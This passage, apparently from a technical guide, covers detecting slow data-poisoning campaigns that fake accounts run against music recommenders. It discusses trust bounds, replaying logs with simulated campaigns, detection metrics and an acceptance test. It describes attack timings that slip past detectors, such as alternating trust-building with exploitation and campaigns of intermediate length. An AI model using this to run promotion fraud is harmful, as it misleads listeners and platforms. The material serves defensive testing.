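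The bound also covers only the immediate effect of a rating on a prediction. In an online recommender, a fake play also changes the model that makes later predictions. Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker can easily anticipate such delayed effects, but they left delayed effects to future work. The bound applies to each listener separately, so an attacker can do up to c of damage to each one.

Yu and colleagues tested DSybil against attackers who alternated between earning trust and exploiting it. The most damaging schedule they found was five days of voting for good stories followed by one day of voting for bad ones. The losses stayed below the theoretical worst case. Whenever fake accounts use their trust to get a bad story recommended, they lose at least half of the trust they used. They can regain it only by voting for good stories that lack enough trusted votes, and such stories become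 rarer as the guides gain trust.

But the bound allows far more bad recommendations than a promotion campaign needs. At 20 stories a day, a rate of 12 per cent comes to about 870 bad recommendations a year, and 4 per cent to about 290. A campaign for one song needs only one or two per listener. If the listener likes the song, DSybil records no loss, even though the fake accounts have put it ahead of songs with more genuine support.

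*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* covers a related problem, in which people repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another. Under its method, each user's worst-case total loss grows more slowly than the number of interactions, so the average loss per interaction falls over time. Again, this limits a user's total loss but doesn't protect any particular decision.

PORE's guarantee depends only on the number of fake users, so accounts can't earn trust. A patient attacker can still add accounts until there are more than e, the maximum the guarantee covers. The calculation must also start from clean data. If the operator repeats it on data collected during a campaign, PORE may certify recommendations that the campaign has already changed.

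An operator worried about one song could use the trusted cohort to limit its rise directly. The cohort normally supplies 10 per cent of the song's plays, so if it plays the song 100 times a day, the operator expects about 1,000 plays in total. The operator could scale down the weight of plays from outside the cohort to keep the weighted total at or below 1,050. In the moving-average model, this would keep the displacement caused by fake accounts outside the cohort to about 0.05 radii, however long the campaign lasted. The limit is imprecise, since chance alone changes the cohort's 14-day average by about 5 per cent. It would also slow the rise of any song that first becomes popular outside the cohort.

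## Testing the detector before relying on it

The detection delays given so far come from formulas that assume independent days and a known average. Real traffic meets neither assumption, so an operator should test its detector on past data first. It can insert simulated campaigns into an old log, run the log through a copy of the recommender and see when the detector raises an alarm.

### Replaying the log

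1. Set the detector's thresholds on an early part of the log, and keep a later part for the test.
2. Restore the recommender from a snapshot taken at the start of the test period.
3. Feed in the log in time order. Update the model on the same schedule and with the same fraud filters as in service, and let the detector use only data that existed at each point.
4. Record every alarm from this clean replay.
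5. Repeat the replay with simulated campaigns that start on different dates.
6. On the day of each alarm, compare the model with its counterpart from the clean replay.

The last step measures displacement directly, which is impossible in a live service. Both replays should use the same random starting values.

A test can replay the log in order and still update the model unrealistically. *Situating Recommender Systems in Practice* (2022) distinguishes data that arrive as a stream from a model that can be updated incrementally. If the test retrains from scratch on the whole log every week, but the real model forgets old data, the test will probably understate how much a slow campaign can influence the model.

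Replays take a lot of computing, so the operator can insert several campaigns into each one, as long as they use different accounts and unrelated songs. It can also train the model on a sample of users, but the detector should still run on the full log. In a random tenth of users, the song in the running example would get about 100 genuine plays a day, with a standard deviation of about 11. The campaign's peak would be 18 fake plays, or 1.6 standard deviations instead of 3, and the detector would look worse than it is.

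The listeners in an old log can't respond to a song that the campaign has pushed up the rankings, so the operator can run the test once without any response and once with extra plays based on past promotions. The operator can also test with simulated users. *Interactive System-wise Anomaly Detection* (2023) used a simulated online shop to look for abnormal users, who made up 1 per cent of the 10,000 users. The simulated users click on what the system shows them, but they may not behave like real ones, and the test gave each user only ten rounds of recommendations.

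The clean replay may also contain campaigns that nobody noticed at the time. Lathia and colleagues point out that false alarms on real data "may very well be attacks", so someone should investigate a sample of them before counting them as errors.

### Campaigns of different lengths

The simulated campaigns should include both short and long campaigns. Each campaign in the table adds about 5,490 fake plays to the song in the running example and grows by the same amount every day. The recommender's window is 10,000 interactions. The CUSUM and the single-day test are each set to give one false alarm a day across 100,000 songs, and the calculation leaves out noise.

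| Length | Attacker share on the last day | Displacement passes 0.05 radii | CUSUM alarm | Single-day alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 58% | day 2 | day 3 | day 2 |
| 30 days | 26% | day 11 | day 15 | day 22 |
| 60 days | 15% | day 26 | day 32 | none |
| 180 days | 6% | day 158 | day 124 | none |

The single-day test detects the one-week campaign on the day it passes the limit, and CUSUM detects the six-month campaign well before it passes the limit. Both tests detect campaigns of intermediate length too late. An operator who tried only a sudden burst and a very slow campaign would not have discovered this.

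*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) describes an attack's timing with two numbers. Duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last, and earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began. The paper assumes that attackers can't backdate their data, which is reasonable for a platform that records its own times. For slow poisoning, the tester also needs to vary how fast the campaign grows, because a flat campaign and a growing one can have the same duration and earliness.

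The campaigns should also differ in the age of their accounts, the number of networks they use and the popularity of their targets. A detector that works on a song with 1,000 plays a day may fail on a song with only four plays a day.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| False alarms per month | Alarms across the whole catalogue in the clean replay, except any that turn out to be real campaigns |
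| Detection delay | Days from the first fake play to the first alarm on the target |
| Displacement at detection | Difference between the target's learned values in the two replays on the day of the alarm |
| Fake activity at detection | Fake plays that have reached the model by the alarm |
| Genuine users wrongly restricted | Real accounts that the operator would have banned, or whose plays it would have held out of training |
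| Campaigns never found | Fraction of simulated campaigns that end without an alarm on the target |

If the clean replay also raised an alarm on the same song at about the same time, the tester should not credit the detector with finding the campaign.

Detection delay means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that raises alarms constantly has almost no delay. In *Detection of Intrusions in Computer Networks*, Tartakovsky and colleagues (2006) therefore looked for the shortest average delay at a given false-alarm rate. The detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate. *Detection of Shilling Attack Based on T-distribution on the Dynamic Time Intervals* (2019) reports a satisfactory detection rate but concludes that the method's false-alarm rate still needs to improve.

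An average delay also leaves out missed campaigns. Suppose one detector finds four of ten campaigns on day 10 and never finds the others, while another finds all ten on day 20. The first has the shorter average delay, but the second is better if the deadline is day 26. The operator should therefore report how many campaigns the detector found by the deadline.

Lathia and colleagues measured precision and recall for whole attacks, which is closer to what an operator needs than scores for individual accounts. But precision depends on how many attacks the tester inserts. A detector that finds every campaign and gives 30 false alarms in a month has a precision of 50 per cent if there are 30 campaigns that month, but only 9 per cent if there are three.

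They also defined an attack's impact as the fraction of all ratings in the current period that are fake. If an attack targets a single item, the operator should calculate this fraction from that item's ratings alone.

False alarms can cause more genuine users to be restricted than correct alarms do. In the running example, the account detector wrongly flagged 880 of the song's 20,000 genuine listeners. If the operator held back flagged accounts' plays after every alarm, 30 false alarms a month on songs of this size would stop about 26,000 genuine listeners a month from influencing a song's ranking, though some people might be counted more than once.

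### Why F1 on profiles is not enough

Many studies of shilling detectors report F1 for a set of genuine and fake profiles, which measures how well a detector labels completed profiles when fake accounts make up a certain fraction of the set. An operator facing slow poisoning needs to know whether the detector will raise an alarm before the fake accounts have changed the model too much. F1 on a shuffled set of profiles doesn't measure this because shuffling removes the dates.

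Completed profiles also contain more evidence than the detector would have before the displacement passes the limit. In the running example, that happens on day 26, when the average fake account has played the target fewer than two times. By day 60, it has played the target about nine times. Lathia and colleagues made the same general objection to earlier classifiers, which assumed that all the fake profiles were already complete.

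A random split can also put accounts from one campaign in both the training set and the test set, so the detector gets credit for recognising a campaign it has already seen. Swarup and colleagues split their data by date, which is better, but they still scored individual users. Their results also depend on the fraction of fake accounts in the test set, as in the earlier calculation for TH-GNN.

F1 is still useful for comparing methods that list suspects after an alarm. For that purpose, the tester should calculate it on the listeners of a flagged song, using only their activity up to the day of the alarm.

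### What published tests cover

Most published tests of attacks on recommenders add all the fake profiles to a dataset and then train the model once. *SemanticShield* uses this set-up, as do Mao and colleagues. *AlignPoison* (2026) also uses it, mixing a fixed fraction of fake histories into the training data of recommenders that generate their recommendations one piece at a time. These tests can measure how much damage a finished attack does, but they set no deadline for detecting it.

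A few studies come closer to testing detection of slow poisoning. Shams and Leith add fake ratings in successive blocks, but the blocks have no dates. *Sequential Attack Detection in Recommender Systems* tests new profiles in order, and Aktukmak's dissertation reports both the method's detection rate and how well it detects attacks in sequence. However, the method covers only new accounts.

The closest published test found so far is by Lathia and colleagues, who spread attacks over as many as 100 weekly updates, using five samples of 10,000 Netflix users. When they tested their monitors, they started attacks at every possible week and averaged the results, so the outcome did not depend on a single start date.

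But those long attacks had no target item, and in the test of the item monitor, all the fake accounts rated the target at the same time. The recommender also trained on every rating up to the current week, so old genuine ratings kept their full weight, which favours the defender.

Lathia and colleagues report that their defences gave no false alarms on the original ratings. That is hard to reconcile with the item monitor's precision of about 70 per cent, since the items it wrongly flagged had only genuine ratings. An operator should not assume that the monitor will give no false alarms.

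Wang and Feizi simulate regular updates over a longer period, but for a model that classifies news headlines. Their benchmark contains about 192,000 headlines from 2012 to 2017. For each month in the second half, a model trained on all earlier months predicts which section of the news site each headline appeared in. The score is the fraction of headlines classified correctly despite any attack within a given duration or earliness. The score measures how well a model resists poisoning, not how soon a detector finds it.

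None of these studies tests a slowly growing campaign for one item against a recommender that updates continuously, so most of the evidence that slow poisoning can be detected comes from other systems. Kloft and Laskov checked their displacement formula on web requests, and the boiling frog experiments used network traffic. The theory behind CUSUM is general, but the method has been used mainly in fields such as manufacturing, public health and intrusion detection. SynchroTrap found real coordinated accounts on Facebook and Instagram, but it was not used to detect changes in a recommender.

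There is direct evidence that fake profiles can change recommendations and that short attacks leave detectable traces in ratings. Cumulative tests can reasonably be expected to detect slower attacks on recommenders too, but their delays and false-alarm rates are largely unmeasured. For now, an operator's own replay is probably better evidence than any published score.

### Attackers who adapt

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) report in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* that adaptive coordinated agents cut the F1 of five profile detectors to about 0.3, whereas earlier attacks left it between about 0.67 and 0.93. A high score against a fixed set of attacks therefore poorly predicts how a detector will do once attackers start responding to it.

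The result concerns detectors that judge profiles. It doesn't show that adaptive accounts can also escape a drift test on the target song's plays, since they still have to add plays to move the song in the recommendations. The drift test needs to be evaluated separately against attackers who adapt.

The operator can ask a separate team to play the attacker on an isolated copy of the system. The team gets a fixed number of accounts and may change its plan after each simulated week. It should see only what a real attacker could see, such as the song's rank and which of its own accounts are still open. Lathia and colleagues cite an earlier study of a rating system in which real people acted as attackers, each controlling 50 fake accounts.

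The detector's developers should not see these campaigns until they have finalized its settings. If they then adjust the detector to catch these campaigns, they need new ones for the next test. The operator should report the worst result separately, because an attacker who finds a weakness will keep using it.

### An acceptance test for the running example

Suppose the service has 100,000 songs and its recommender has a window of 10,000 interactions. The displacement passes 0.05 radii on day 26, and the operator needs two days to review an alarm and hold back suspect plays, so the alarm has to come by day 24. The test includes a three-month clean replay and 120 simulated campaigns on songs of similar size, half using new accounts and half using old ones.

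| Measure | Requirement | Result that fails the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Alarm by day 24 in at least 54 of the 60 campaigns of each type | Seven or more late or missing alarms for either type |
| Displacement at detection | At most 0.05 radii in at least 54 of the 60 campaigns of each type | More than 0.05 radii, or no alarm, in seven or more of either type |
| Fake activity at detection | Median of at most 900 fake plays for each type | A higher median for either type |
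| False alarms | At most 30 a month across the catalogue | More than 90 in three months |
| Genuine users wrongly restricted | At most 30,000 a month with plays on hold, and at most 5% of banned accounts genuine | A higher figure for either |
| Campaigns never found | At most one of each type by day 60 | Two or more of either type |

Sixty campaigns of each type are enough to separate a good detector from a mediocre one. A detector with a 95 per cent chance of raising the alarm in time on each campaign has about a 97 per cent chance of meeting the delay requirement. A detector with only an 80 per cent chance on each campaign has about a 3 per cent chance of meeting it. These figures assume that results for different campaigns are independent.

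Suppose the operator tests a detector that runs two CUSUMs for each song, one on all plays and one on plays from accounts less than 90 days old. To keep the total at 30 false alarms a month, each CUSUM needs a threshold of about 19.1 with k = 0.25. Against the campaigns that use new accounts, the alarm comes around day 14, after 315 fake plays, so the detector easily meets the delay requirement.

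Only the CUSUM on all plays can detect the campaigns with old accounts. It raises an alarm on about day 33, after 1,683 fake plays, when the displacement is about 0.07 radii. Noise would make a few of these alarms come as early as day 24, but far fewer than 54 of 60, so the detector fails. It would have passed if every simulated campaign had used new accounts.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem because it would cause too many false alarms. Even without noise, the CUSUM on all plays would need a threshold of about 9.5 to raise the alarm on day 24, and it would then give about 1,900 false alarms a month. To pass the test, the detector needs another source of evidence, such as the devices and networks behind the plays. Otherwise, the operator has to accept a larger displacement or give the recommender a longer memory.
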